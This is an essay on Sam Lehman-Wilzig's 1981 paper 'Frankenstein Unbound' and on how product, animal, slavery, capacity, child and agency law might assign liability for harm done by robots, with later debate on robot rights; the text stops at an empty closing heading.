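# Sam Lehman-Wilzig's 1981 paper "Frankenstein Unbound" and the legal status of artificial intelligence

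## The author, the 1981 paper and the harms it foresaw

*Frankenstein Unbound: Towards a Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* is a sixteen-page paper by Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist who taught at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. It came out in December 1981 in *Futures*, a journal of forecasting and planning. Lehman-Wilzig thought that machines able to do harm on their own account were becoming possible, and he wanted to know which existing branches of law could deal with them. He used the word "humanoid" for an artificially intelligent machine advanced enough to raise the question of its own responsibility. The first half is mostly a forecast of what these machines could do and how they might threaten people. In the second half, he works through six legal categories, from the law on defective products to the law on agents, and considers how far each would fit.

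Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, places the paper first among the articles, from the late twentieth century onwards, that considered in some depth whether an artificial entity could have rights or be a legal person. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, such as a human being or a company. Philosophers had touched on the question before. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem faster than anyone expected. But Putnam was interested in the concept of mind, while Lehman-Wilzig focused on what a legal system would have to do.

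### From a conference talk to a journal article

Lehman-Wilzig trained in political science, not law or computing. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was born in New York in 1949, studied political science at the City College of New York and received a doctorate in government from Harvard in 1976. He spent a year working on education in the office of New York City's comptroller, then joined Bar-Ilan University in October 1977 and stayed until mandatory retirement in August 2017. Most of his research concerned political communication, new media and public protest in Israel, and he chaired the university's Department of Political Studies and later its School of Communication. Since 2023 he has headed the communications department at the Peres Academic Center, and he still writes a regular column.

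The future of technology was a smaller part of Lehman-Wilzig's work. The earliest paper he lists under *Future Technology & Society* is "Science Fiction as Futurist Prediction", a 1977 essay on the novelists Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. That background helps to explain why the 1981 paper uses stories as well as laboratory research to illustrate what a machine might do, a mix that would look odd in a law review.

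The paper began as a talk at "Apollo Agonistes: The Humanities in a Computerized World", a three-day international conference held by the State University of New York at Albany in April 1979. Lehman-Wilzig, then 29 and a senior instructor, titled the talk "Frankenstein Unbound: The Computer/Criminal in the Cyborg Age". He revised and expanded the text for *Futures*, and the subtitle changed to refer to the legal definition of artificial intelligence instead of the criminal machine. The abstract still includes a "specific emphasis on 'humanoid' criminality".

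In passages quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research*, Lehman-Wilzig called his article "preliminary discussion" and "jurisprudential speculation", and added that the Anglo-Saxon legal tradition is "generally averse to" such speculation. His list of conference papers shows that he continued to work on the topic, although Harris believed the article was his first and last on it. In April 1982, four months after publication, Lehman-Wilzig spoke on "Philosophical Implications of Artificial Intelligence" to the Israel Philosophical Association in Haifa, and he returned to machines and the law decades later.

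### What "cybernetics" and "artificial intelligence" meant

The paper uses the term "cybernetics", which has nearly vanished, and "artificial intelligence", whose meaning has changed. "Cybernetics" was the name the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1948 to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a device measures the gap between its present state and a target state and acts to close it. Thermostats work this way, as do servo-mechanisms, which are motors that correct their own position. "Artificial intelligence" got its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By 1980 it mostly meant programming digital computers to do things that seem to need intelligence in people, such as playing chess, proving theorems or diagnosing an illness from rules that doctors had supplied.

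Lehman-Wilzig treated cybernetics and AI as one subject. He wrote of what "cyberneticists" had done with "AI constructs", and he called the rules that would one day govern them "cybernetic law". This matters for his forecast, because his evidence for what machines could do comes largely from the cybernetics of the 1950s and early 1960s, and very little of it comes from the programs that AI laboratories were writing when he gave his talk.

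### Six powers

The forecast opens with a claim about the present. Its wording survives at length in McNally and Inayatullah's *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, an essay of the later 1980s by two planners in Hawaii's court system. The powers of AI machines, Lehman-Wilzig wrote, were already "both impressive and worrisome". Cyberneticists had "already created or proven" that machines could do six things:

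1. Imitate the behaviour of any other machine. His source was John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*.
2. Show curiosity by moving about to investigate their surroundings, react to the sight of themselves, and recognise other machines of their own kind. For this he cited W. Grey Walter's *The Living Brain*.
3. Learn from their own mistakes, according to Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*
4. Be as creative and purposive as human beings, even to the point of looking for purposes to fulfil. This came from an earlier book by Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings*.
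5. Reproduce themselves in five fundamentally different ways, the last of which resembles evolution by random mutation. The source was von Neumann again, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.
6. Live without limit by repairing themselves, which he took from Michael Arbib's *Brains, Machines and Mathematics*.

He ended the list by quoting the science writer David Rorvik on a new breed of robots "that can see, read, talk, learn, and even feel".

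The phrase "created or proven" covers both abilities that engineers have built into a machine and abilities that mathematicians have proved a machine could have. Such a proof may hold only for an idealised machine with unlimited memory or perfect parts. The claims about imitation, self-reproduction and self-repair rest on proofs of this kind.

The claim about imitation goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an abstract machine that can take a coded description of any other computing machine and reproduce its results. Von Neumann's book explains the idea and its use in real computers. The theorem covers anything someone can write as a step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory, but it does not supply the procedure. A 1981 computer could in principle have run a program for telling a dish from a cup, but according to a 1983 article that McNally and Inayatullah quote, no such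 program existed.

Von Neumann's work on reproduction is a deeper result but just as abstract. He imagined an endless grid of identical cells, each in one of 29 states, with a fixed rule by which every cell changes according to its neighbours. He then designed a pattern in the grid that contains a coded description of itself, builds a copy from that description and passes the description on. This showed that, in principle, reproduction requires a certain kind of organisation but nothing unique to living tissue. But the five "ways" are models that von Neumann considered, and he worked out only the grid model in detail. The probabilistic model, which Lehman-Wilzig singled out for its likeness to evolution, was still only a plan when von Neumann died in 1957. In 1981 no robot could manufacture another like itself.

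Much the same is true of the unlimited life span. Arbib's book introduces the mathematics of automata and idealised nerve cells. One of its subjects is how a network with enough duplicate parts can keep computing correctly when some of them fail. Results like these imply that a machine could last for ever only if faults stay rare enough to correct and working replacements never run out.

Grey Walter's evidence is different because he had built something. Walter was a neurophysiologist in Bristol, and his "tortoises" of the late 1940s were small three-wheeled robots with a light sensor, a touch switch and two electronic valves in place of a brain. A tortoise wandered, steered towards moderate light, turned away from strong light and backed off from obstacles. This behaviour is the "curiosity" on Lehman-Wilzig's list. Each tortoise also carried a lamp, which went out when the sensor picked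 up a light. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection attracted the robot and made the lamp go out. The attraction then ceased and the lamp came on again, so the machine flickered and jigged at its own reflection. Two tortoises that met set off a similar dance in each other. Walter remarked that an observer who saw an animal do this might take it for a sign of self-awareness. His demonstration was interesting because it took so little machinery. The tortoise did react to the mirror, but nothing in its circuit amounted to a notion of itself, so "self-recognition" describes what a spectator saw.

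Learning from mistakes is the best supported of the six. Wiener's main example was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which improved with play until it could beat him. The program learned by adjusting the weight it gave to various features of the board, but it did so in a single game with fixed rules and a clear result, which left open how far the method would generalise. McNally and Inayatullah assessed the computers of the mid-1980s against a list of the marks of an expert by Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They concluded that computers could solve problems, explain their results and learn from experience, but could not yet reprogram themselves or break a rule when the situation called for it. An offender in the full sense would presumably need both of these missing abilities.

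The claim about purpose and creativity is the weakest. Wiener's remark about machines that look for purposes concerned the homeostat, a device by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that changed its own wiring at random whenever something disturbed it and stopped when it reached a stable state. "Purpose" here means a condition that a mechanism settles into, and a machine can have a purpose in that sense while being far less purposive than a human being. On the next page, "Frankenstein Unbound" defines creativity as the "juxtaposing of previously existing information". By that definition, a computer with a random-number generator already had some creativity. Anyone who thinks the hard part is knowing which juxtapositions are worth keeping would reject the definition, and with it the claim.

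### Are the machines alive?

After discussing the six powers, Lehman-Wilzig turned to what he called the essential question, whether such machines are "alive". He took his test from John Kemeny, a mathematician, co-inventor of the programming language BASIC and president of Dartmouth College. In *Man and the Computer* (1972), Kemeny listed six marks of a living thing. It has a metabolism, moves about, can reproduce, is a distinct individual, shows intelligence and consists of natural rather than artificial material. According to Lehman-Wilzig, Kemeny concluded that AI servo-mechanisms "clearly pass the test" on all six.

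That verdict is hard to accept as it stands. A tortoise certainly had locomotion. The case for reproducibility depends on von Neumann's grid. A machine has a metabolism only if drawing current from a battery counts as one, but an organism also builds and renews its body from what it takes in. The last criterion, natural composition, is the strangest, because a manufactured object would seem to fail it by definition. Lehman-Wilzig reports that it passes but doesn't explain how.

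Lehman-Wilzig next cited Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had become one of the sharpest critics of artificial intelligence with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Concessions from such a critic were more valuable to Lehman-Wilzig. Weizenbaum granted that a computer could be "complex and autonomous" enough to be called an organism, with a kind of "self-consciousness" and an ability to be "socialized". He also saw no way to set an upper limit on the intelligence such an organism might in principle reach. But he did not expect anything of the kind in the "visible future", and his main argument in the book was that a machine's intelligence would remain alien to human concerns, so people ought not to hand it certain decisions at all. That position allows for very capable machines but gives little support to the idea that they would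 come to resemble human offenders.

Life may also be the wrong thing to test for, since courts routinely hold companies responsible but never bacteria or oak trees, which are alive. Blame depends on something closer to understanding and intention, and philosophers of the time disagreed about those. John Searle argued in 1980, with his "Chinese room" thought experiment, that a machine might appear to understand something without understanding it. Daniel Dennett had suggested in 1971, in a passage that Harris quotes, that it can be practically necessary to treat a complex system "as if it had beliefs and desires", and that deciding whether to do so is much easier than deciding whether a machine is conscious or morally responsible. Lehman-Wilzig left consciousness and free will as open questions.

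The argument about life does support a forecast about how people would regard machines. Lehman-Wilzig expected that the humanoid "may gradually come to be looked on in quasi-human terms" as its intellectual powers approached those of human beings. Weizenbaum's experience suggests that this could happen well before machines had such powers. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that parodied a psychotherapist by picking out key phrases and turning them back on the user, and he was shocked that people became emotionally involved with it and believed it understood them. ELIZA had none of the six powers to any significant degree. The forecast could therefore still come true even though several of the paper's technical premises were badly overstated.

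### The harms

According to the abstract, Lehman-Wilzig suggested "four general categories of AI harmful behaviour", with illustrations from cybernetic research and science fiction. The abstract doesn't name the categories, but its emphasis on "criminality" shows where his interest lay. A serious crime ordinarily requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, so calling a machine criminal raises the question of whether it can intend anything, which an ordinary claim for damages over a faulty appliance does not.

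Lehman-Wilzig speculated freely in two footnotes, which *The History of AI Rights Research* reproduces. In one, he cited N. S. Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at the University of Sussex, for the view that by the twenty-first century society would be arguing over whether robots should vote. From there, Lehman-Wilzig added, it was "but a small step to AI leadership". In the other, he considered people who injure a humanoid and asked, "Is shooting one to be considered murder?" He raised this as a difficulty for the law, not as a plea for the machine. Harris found no expression of moral concern for artificial entities in the article and thought it was motivated by the question of how society should adjust to them.

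The harm robots were actually causing in those years was very different. McNally and Inayatullah describe a machinist at a Michigan company who stepped inside the working range of an industrial robot. The robot's arm, which could not detect him, pinned him against a safety pole and killed him. The authorities treated his death as an industrial accident, and McNally and Inayatullah thought better sensing and more careful programming might have prevented it.

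## Six legal categories for a machine that does harm

Lehman-Wilzig went through six legal categories to work out who would be responsible for harm done by a humanoid. In order, they were product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, children and agency.

McNally and Inayatullah mention in passing a robot guard that shoots an intruder. Suppose that a warehouse company buys such a robot, arms it and tells it to fire only at someone who attacks it. One night it kills an unarmed teenager who has climbed the fence and is already running away. The case would be decided under the common law, the rules that English and American judges have built up case by case, which differ somewhat from place to place. The answer would be easy if the company had told the robot to shoot anyone who came in. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple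 who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. Liability is harder to decide when a machine does something nobody told it to do.

### Product liability

Product liability makes those who supply a defective product pay for the harm it causes. By 1981 American courts had made much of this liability strict, so a victim did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Lehman-Wilzig, borrowing from a 1974 textbook by S. M. Waddams, listed importers, wholesalers, retailers, repairers, installers, inspectors and certifiers as possible defendants.

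This category requires no assumptions about the machine's mind. The law would treat the robot guard like a toaster with bad wiring. The teenager's family would sue the manufacturer and the sellers, and the robot would only be evidence in the case. The warehouse company would pay if it had been careless, for instance by skipping repairs.

The difficulty is proving a defect. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, describes the three kinds that American law recognises. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, which copies of software rarely do. For a design defect, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that is hard when nobody can explain how the system reached its decision. The third kind is a failure to warn, which suppliers can easily avoid by attaching a long list of warnings. Lior still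 advises victims who can prove one of these defects to sue on it.

Lior had in mind systems that learn from data, which were not on sale in 1981. But McNally and Inayatullah had already predicted that the manufacturer of such a system would defend itself by arguing that the robot had reprogrammed itself since the sale, or that its new owner had reprogrammed it. They also wondered whether the maker of the robot's arms or the designer of its software would be blamed if it killed someone.

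### Dangerous animals

Animal law makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for the harm it does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives the example of a farmer's pet wolf that escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer must pay even if the wolf had always been tame. The traditional rule for dogs and other domestic animals is milder, and lawyers sometimes summarise it as "every dog gets one free bite". Lior explains that the owner is strictly liable only after learning, or having reason to know, that the particular animal is unusually dangerous.

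McNally and Inayatullah thought this body of law would become relevant once robots could move around by themselves. Like a robot, an animal acts without instructions and can surprise a careful owner. If a court compared the robot guard to a wolf, the warehouse company would have to pay even if it had been careful and the robot was well built. If the court compared it to a dog, the company could argue that the robot had never shot anyone before. The family might face another obstacle, because American courts have often refused to apply the strict rule in favour of trespassers.

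Lior doubts that anyone could say which machines are wild. People have programmed and trained all of them for some human purpose, so in a sense all are domesticated, yet many remain unpredictable. Animals also have needs and desires apart from the uses people find for them. A more practical problem is that animal law has no place for a manufacturer, because nobody designs animals. A court that applied only this law to the robot guard would let the maker of a badly designed machine escape liability and leave the owner to pay.

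### Slavery

Slave law treated slaves as property but also held them responsible for crimes. In Selkälä and Rajavuori's *Traditions, Myths, and Utopias of Personhood* (2017), a special issue of the *German Law Journal*, the legal theorist Visa Kurki points out that the Roman jurist Gaius discussed slaves both as things and as persons. In the United States, owners could buy and sell slaves, but slaves could also be prosecuted for crimes. They had some legal protection too. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 set a fine of £700 for wilfully murdering a slave.

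When a slave caused damage, Roman law let the owner either pay compensation or hand the slave over to the victim. McNally and Inayatullah suggested that, because a robot has no money to pay a fine, the injured party could similarly take the robot and put it to work. Their discussion of slavery is largely their own argument, not a summary of Lehman-Wilzig. It relies on the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who observed that a beaten slave could not sue for his own suffering, although the owner could sue for the loss. McNally and Inayatullah thought slave law was the body of law people were most likely to apply to robots, given how some nations, races and sexes dominated others.

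If slave law applied to the robot guard, the warehouse company would have to pay the family or surrender the robot, and the robot itself would also stand trial for murder. That trial makes sense only if the robot can intend to kill. Courts could convict slaves because slaves were human beings who understood what they did, though slaveholders denied them rights despite that understanding. With a humanoid, that understanding would be in dispute. McNally and Inayatullah noticed that an owner facing blame would have a strong motive to argue that the robot knew what it was doing. If the argument succeeded, the robot might be able to bring its own case.

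Lior rejects the comparison partly because the public would find it repugnant and partly because the law of agency can make the owner pay without it.

### Diminished capacity and children

Lehman-Wilzig's fourth category covers individuals who are "legally independent" but less able than others to initiate acts or to understand the consequences "at the time they are being committed". An adult with a severe mental disorder, for example, is still a person in law and has no owner, and nobody else is automatically liable for what that person does. A criminal court may reduce the charge or order treatment instead of punishment, but a civil court will generally still make the person pay for the damage.

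The robot guard therefore becomes the main defendant. The court would ask what the robot understood when it fired, and whether it mistook a fleeing teenager for an attacker. If it did, the equivalent of treatment would presumably be reprogramming. The robot owns nothing, so to get compensation the family would have to show that the warehouse company was itself careless.

McNally and Inayatullah objected that robots would probably be the most intelligent of species, and that the real doubt was about their morality. This is a good objection because courts ask whether a defendant falls short of ordinary human understanding, and a robot guard might see and calculate better than any person yet have no idea why a life matters. McNally and Inayatullah preferred to compare robots to children, particularly the "whiz kid", who is "high in brain power and low in wisdom".

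Children have a limited legal status. They cannot vote, they can make few binding contracts, and the youngest cannot be guilty of a crime. Their parents do not automatically pay for the harm they do. According to Lior, American parents are liable for negligent supervision only if they knew of the child's tendency to cause that kind of harm and failed to act. A warehouse company in the parent's place would pay only if it had ignored a warning, such as an earlier incident in which the robot aimed at a delivery driver, and without such a warning perhaps nobody would pay.

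Lior asks who the parent of a machine would be, since its owner, designer, trainer and programmer all have some claim to the role. Lior adds that the law corrects children so that they will grow into responsible adults, and people don't build robot guards for that purpose. The teenager's family could also do much worse if a court treated the robot as a child rather than as a wolf. Crediting a machine with more of a mind tends to weaken the claim against its owner, which gives courts a practical reason not to.

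### Agency

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Contracts that the agent signs with the principal's authority bind the principal, and an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Lehman-Wilzig thought the category of agency was "already tailor-made" for the humanoid.

He drew two reasons from textbooks by S. J. Stoljar and W. A. Seavey. The first was that an agent needs no legal capacity of its own. The agent is "a sort of tool" for the principal, so a slave, an infant or an insane person could do the job, and judges had even described agents as human machines. Anyone "in fact capable of performing the functions involved" could be an agent. The second reason was that the agent need not formally accept the role. He relied on a passage stating that "[a]cceptance by the other is unnecessary" once the principal has communicated that the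 other is to act on the principal's account and under the principal's orders.

Agency is attractive because it seems to let a court go straight to the person who gave the orders. The five earlier categories require the court to decide what sort of thing a humanoid is.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow although it is not itself law, partly supports Lehman-Wilzig's argument. He was nearly right about capacity. Under section 3.05, "any person" can ordinarily be an agent, and the agent's own capacity affects only what the agent personally owes to others. He was half right about acceptance. Authority to act arises from what the principal communicates to the agent, as Seavey argued, but the full relationship of agency exists only if the agent consents to act. The edition of the Restatement in use in 1981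 had the same requirement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats consent as a basic difference between human agents and software, because a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control and a program does not. The missing consent may not matter much, though, when a machine injures a stranger. Consent explains why an agent owes loyalty to the principal, and the teenager's family has no interest in whether the robot guard was loyal to the warehouse company.

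The words "any person" are a bigger obstacle. A comment on section 1.04, which Lior quotes, excludes computer programs from being principals or agents and continues, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Someone whose software goes wrong is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool, even when nobody could have anticipated the fault. Lehman-Wilzig's sources had also called the agent an instrument, but they meant human beings whose legal incapacity did not matter, while the Restatement's editors used the same idea to keep software out of agency law.

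Lior replies that "at present" meant 2006, and that the comment should change now that programs make decisions differently. Most American lawyers have not accepted this. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, though it notes some dissent. A piece in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, still relies on the "instrumentalities" sentence to discuss whose access rights a user's software has. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority, but advise against applying it directly to software. This is partly because treating programs as agents helps people who want to argue that programs are, or will be, conscious. If they are right, treating machines as agents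 does not avoid the question of the machine's nature as neatly as Lehman-Wilzig hoped.

Whether the robot guard is an agent or a tool would affect who pays for the shooting. If the robot is a tool, the warehouse company pays only if it was careless, and otherwise the family must prove a defect against the manufacturer. If the robot counts as an employee, the company pays even if it was not at fault, provided that the shooting fell within the scope of the robot's work. Guarding the yard was clearly within that scope. But under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope of employment by pursuing an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, so a court would have to ask what the robot intended. The employer's liability is also for a tort, a civil wrong, "committed by its employee", and it is unclear how something without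 legal duties could commit one.

Agency is even less useful for dealing with the "humanoid criminality" that the abstract emphasises. A person who uses a small child or an insane adult to carry out a crime is guilty of that crime, and by the same reasoning so would be an owner who ordered a robot to kill. But the warehouse company gave no such order. A manager might be guilty of manslaughter for extreme carelessness, but otherwise nobody would be criminally liable.

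### The step from product to animal

Lehman-Wilzig called the move from the first category, product liability, to the second, the law on animals, "a quantum jump from a metaphysical standpoint", though he conceded that the two differ little in who must pay for what. As long as robots were mere machines, he argued, no one had to take a view of their essence. Applying animal law to them would open a "Pandora's Box", because the machine would become a legal entity "with properties of consciousness, if not some semblance of free will". Development towards the "higher" categories would then be "inexorable".

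The concession is too hasty. Both kinds of liability can be strict, but one falls mainly on the manufacturer and the other on the owner. In the robot guard case, that difference determines which company pays.

The claim about consciousness is weaker still. A wolf's owner is liable because wolves are dangerous, and a dog's owner is liable because of what the owner knew about the dog. Neither rule requires a court to decide anything about the animal's inner life. In the 1860s, the English judges in *Rylands v Fletcher* applied much the same reasoning to a landowner whose reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine. They compared him to a landowner whose cattle had strayed, and held him liable without proof of carelessness. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) group strict liability for animals with product liability, as two ways of holding a person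 responsible for harm done by an object. On their account, a robot that moved from animal liability to product liability would still be an object.

History also counts against the idea that one step leads to the next. Owners have been strictly liable for animals for centuries, and animals are still property. If anything, the law has moved the other way. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children, and Alexander and colleagues note that medieval Europeans sometimes thought an animal or object that caused harm contained an evil spirit. Later courts gave up such trials and dealt with the owner. Slave law is a second counterexample. American courts treated slaves as capable of crime for generations without concluding that they must be free, and it took a civil war and a constitutional amendment to end slavery. Legal categories can also overlap, so they are not successive steps.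 Kurki points out that a being can be property and a person for different legal purposes, and that some beings are neither. An outlaw, for example, had lost the protection of the law but was not for sale.

The best reply on Lehman-Wilzig's behalf is that animals stayed in one legal category because their abilities stayed the same, whereas machines improve. He compared the legal development to "the physical expansion of robotic powers", so he may have meant that the law would move machines into higher categories as they improved. Even so, the legal standing of animals has shifted a little. Since 1990, animals have not been classed as things under the German Civil Code, although the rules on things still apply to them unless another law provides otherwise.

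Lior supports the reply by arguing that duties tend to bring rights with them. If a machine must answer for the damage it does, it seems fair that a person who damages the machine should answer for that too. But animal law imposes no duties on animals, so the pressure to grant machines rights would begin later, when a court first held a machine itself responsible. In Lehman-Wilzig's list, that happens under slavery, where the robot guard could stand trial. A legislature could avoid reaching that point by keeping the owner liable, however clever the robot became.

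## How later writers on robot law used the paper, and where the law went

In April 2026, Bar-Ilan University's record of "Frankenstein Unbound" showed 58 citations in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, or a little over one a year. The true total is probably higher, because Scopus has limited coverage of American law reviews, but it is still modest. The paper's influence is easy to overstate, because any lawyer looking for rules about a thing that acts would soon think of products, animals, slaves and agents. A later writer who compares robots to slaves may never have heard of Lehman-Wilzig, so a reference to the paper is better evidence of influence than a similar comparison.

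### From liability to rights

"The Rights of Robots", a 1988 essay by McNally and Inayatullah in *Futures*, made the fullest early use of the paper. It called Lehman-Wilzig's paper a "landmark article" and adopted his six categories in the same order. But McNally and Inayatullah used them for a different purpose, as part of their planning office's work at the Hawaii courts, which was to look for issues that few officials had noticed and that might one day matter a great deal. They chose robot rights despite what they called "constant ridicule". They thought there was a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, a period that ends in the late 2030s.

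Lehman-Wilzig had mainly asked who is legally responsible for the damage a machine does, while McNally and Inayatullah asked whether the machine could be a party to the case. They borrowed a test from Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a 1972 essay on legal rights for nature. According to Stone, a thing holds legal rights if it can bring a case, if the court must take injury to the thing itself into account, and if the remedy benefits it. If a vandal smashed a household robot today, the owner would sue for the cost of repair and keep the money, which meets none of these conditions. If a guardian could sue in the robot's name for the harm to the robot, and the court had to spend the damages on restoring it, the robot would have rights in Stone's sense. Nobody would have to prove that it was conscious, since Stone designed the test for things like trees and streams.

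To explain how such a change might happen, McNally and Inayatullah used a theory by Neal Milner, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, based on the histories of women's, children's and disabled people's rights. In his account, people first come to see a group as rational, and an ideology develops to justify this view. The institutions that control the group then begin to change. Supporters form networks with lawyers, legal representation becomes available and later routine, and finally the government acts for the group. McNally and Inayatullah expected the first step to be the hardest for robots. They also thought that robots would gain rights only if this strengthened the capitalist system, most likely in a crisis when the law had become too unpredictable for business.

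McNally and Inayatullah's most original addition was to draw on non-Western views, including Buddhist and American Indian thought and the work of the Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar, who believed that everything has some degree of mind and that technology might one day carry more of it. On these views, a robot could deserve rights for what it is, however little it resembles a person. Lehman-Wilzig, by contrast, had tried to show that machines were coming to meet the criteria for life. McNally and Inayatullah repeated his evidence but pointed out that it assumed a brain could be compared to a computer.

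The two halves of their argument don't fit together well. Milner's first stage requires people to see robots as rational, which is the Western standard that the other traditions were supposed to make unnecessary. McNally and Inayatullah noticed this and conceded that, given the dominance of the West, robots might have to meet that standard anyway. They also relied on Stone's remark that each extension of rights had seemed "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. The remark is a good reason not to dismiss the idea, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it leaves out the unthinkable changes that never happened.

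One of their examples shows how far ahead of events the forecast was. They reported that some Japanese companies paid union dues for their robots, and suggested that supporters might claim rights for robots in return. Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, describes a similar case. Fujitsu offered to pay dues for the robots in a factory where robots made other robots, but Japan's labour ministry ruled that a robot could not join a union.

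McNally and Inayatullah also had some doubts about the six categories. They called them "useful heuristics" but suspected that robots might need entirely new legal principles. They then imagined a "bold lawyer" who would one day argue that a robot should be treated as a person.

### Other routes to the same questions

Several American legal writers covered similar ground in the decade after 1981. One was Michael Gemignani, a dean at Ball State University with both a doctorate and a law degree, who did not cite Lehman-Wilzig. In *Laying Down The Law To Robots*, Gemignani (1984) raised a problem with product liability that arises whether or not a machine has a mind. Strict liability applies to defective products but not to the mistakes of professionals. A doctor is liable for an error only if it was careless. If a robot takes over the work, the same error may fall under strict liability, even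 if the robot makes fewer errors than the doctor did. Gemignani imagined robot pilots that made flying safer overall, and asked whether one with faulty wiring should count as "unreasonably dangerous".

He left the question open, but the reasons he lists for strict liability suggest an answer. Strict liability spreads the cost of accidents and spares victims the often impossible task of proving carelessness. Both reasons still apply when accidents become rarer, and a manufacturer with fewer crashes has fewer claims to pay.

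Robert Freitas (1985), a California lawyer, wrote a more playful piece, *The Legal Rights of Robots*, for the magazine *Student Lawyer*. It does not mention Lehman-Wilzig, but this proves little because the online version comes from an earlier draft and has no reference list. Freitas describes a warehouse worker killed in 1979 by a one-ton robot from Litton Industries. The law treated the robot as property, and the worker's family sued the company and won $10 million.

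Freitas also raised a problem that the six categories are poorly suited to handle. A robot's mind is software, so its owner can copy it, erase it or move it to another body. Suppose a robot commits a crime while running an aggressive program and is running a mild one when the police arrive. Freitas asked whether the arrest would be false, and whether every other copy of the aggressive program would be guilty too. A similar problem arises if someone shoots a robot and its owner restores it from a backup with no memory of the attack. Wolves, slaves and children each have one body and one mind, and the laws about them were written on that assumption. Freitas thought any rights should belong to the software.

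Freitas was less convincing about aircraft. In two cases from 1975 and 1981, courts had treated a pilot's failure to use the autopilot, or decision to switch it off in a crisis, as possible evidence of negligence. He read these cases as the first legal recognition that a robot's judgment could be better than a person's. But a pilot can also be careless in ignoring an altimeter, even though an altimeter has no judgment.

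Wein, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, used slavery, dogs and agency to think about machines, but did not cite Lehman-Wilzig. Unlike Lehman-Wilzig, he collected court decisions about vending machines, lockers and car parks, and compared them with what would have happened if a person had done the same job.

In one of these cases, a ticket machine at an airport car park had apparently given a ticket to a thief on foot, who used it to drive away in a car belonging to a Ms Ellish. When attendants ran a car park, courts usually treated the operator as having taken charge of the cars, with a duty to look after them. They were reluctant to say that a machine could consent to this, so they tended to treat automated car parks as merely renting out space, and Ms Ellish lost her case. Automation could also make a company's position worse. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a motorist had let his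 insurance lapse and then killed a pedestrian. He sent in the overdue premium and told the insurer's agent about the accident, but the company's computer reinstated the policy retroactively anyway. The court held the company to the reinstated policy.

Wein inferred from such differences that machines were turning into "legal agents", with duties but no rights. The cases don't support this. In each, a person or a company won or lost money, and no machine had a legal duty. They show that automation can change what an owner owes. In *Bockhorst*, the judges explained that a computer acts only on the information and directions its programmers supply. Wein also suggested that a machine might count as an independent contractor, which could shield its owner from liability. The victim might then have nobody to collect from, unless the law also required insurance for the machine, as the philosopher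 John Snapper had proposed.

Wein's account of slavery is more useful, because it connects two of Lehman-Wilzig's categories. A master paid for harm done by a slave because the slave was the master's property. When free employees replaced slaves, that reason no longer applied, and the law held employers liable instead because victims needed someone who could afford to pay. Wein argued that when machines replace employees, owners are again liable because the machines are their property. He described automation as slavery "without moral qualm".

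Lawrence Solum, then a law professor in Los Angeles, took the most careful approach in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He wrote that, so far as he knew, Stone was the first legal thinker to raise the question of AI personhood, in a footnote about computers in the 1972 essay. Solum's account leaves out Lehman-Wilzig, although Stone's footnote is hardly an extended treatment.

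Solum imagined two cases. In the first, someone wants to make a program the trustee of a simple trust, holding and managing property for another person's benefit. He thought this might happen gradually. At first the program would only help a human trustee. Then people setting up trusts would tell the trustee to follow the program's investment advice, because it invested better than people did. Finally someone would drop the human trustee to save the fee and remove the risk of embezzlement.

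One objection is that a trustee who mismanages the money must make good the loss, and a program has no assets. Solum replied that the program could carry insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a person could. Punishment is a harder problem, because although a program that cannot steal needs no deterrent, it is unclear what it would mean for a program to deserve a penalty. Another objection is that a program might lack judgment. If the terms of the trust required it to buy Imperial Russian bonds, it might keep buying them after a revolution because the price was low. The law does not have a separate class of trustees for easy trusts, so Solum concluded that a program would have to be able to cope with surprises, make fair choices between beneficiaries and handle a lawsuit. If it could do these things, a court would not need to ask about its inner life.

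In Solum's second case, a machine claims its freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. The machine's inner life matters a great deal to this claim. Solum considered the objections that it would lack consciousness, understanding, feelings or free will, and thought judges and juries would decide largely from experience. People who dealt every day with machines that behaved as if they were conscious would probably come to believe they were, although a good scientific theory of consciousness might show that this belief was wrong. He also rejected the argument that people own whatever they make, because it would let parents own their children.

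The two cases also weigh against Lehman-Wilzig's claim of inevitability. A machine might have the skill to manage a trust without being conscious, or be conscious without having that skill. A court could therefore give a machine one legal role without moving any closer to giving it the rest.

### The slave's fund

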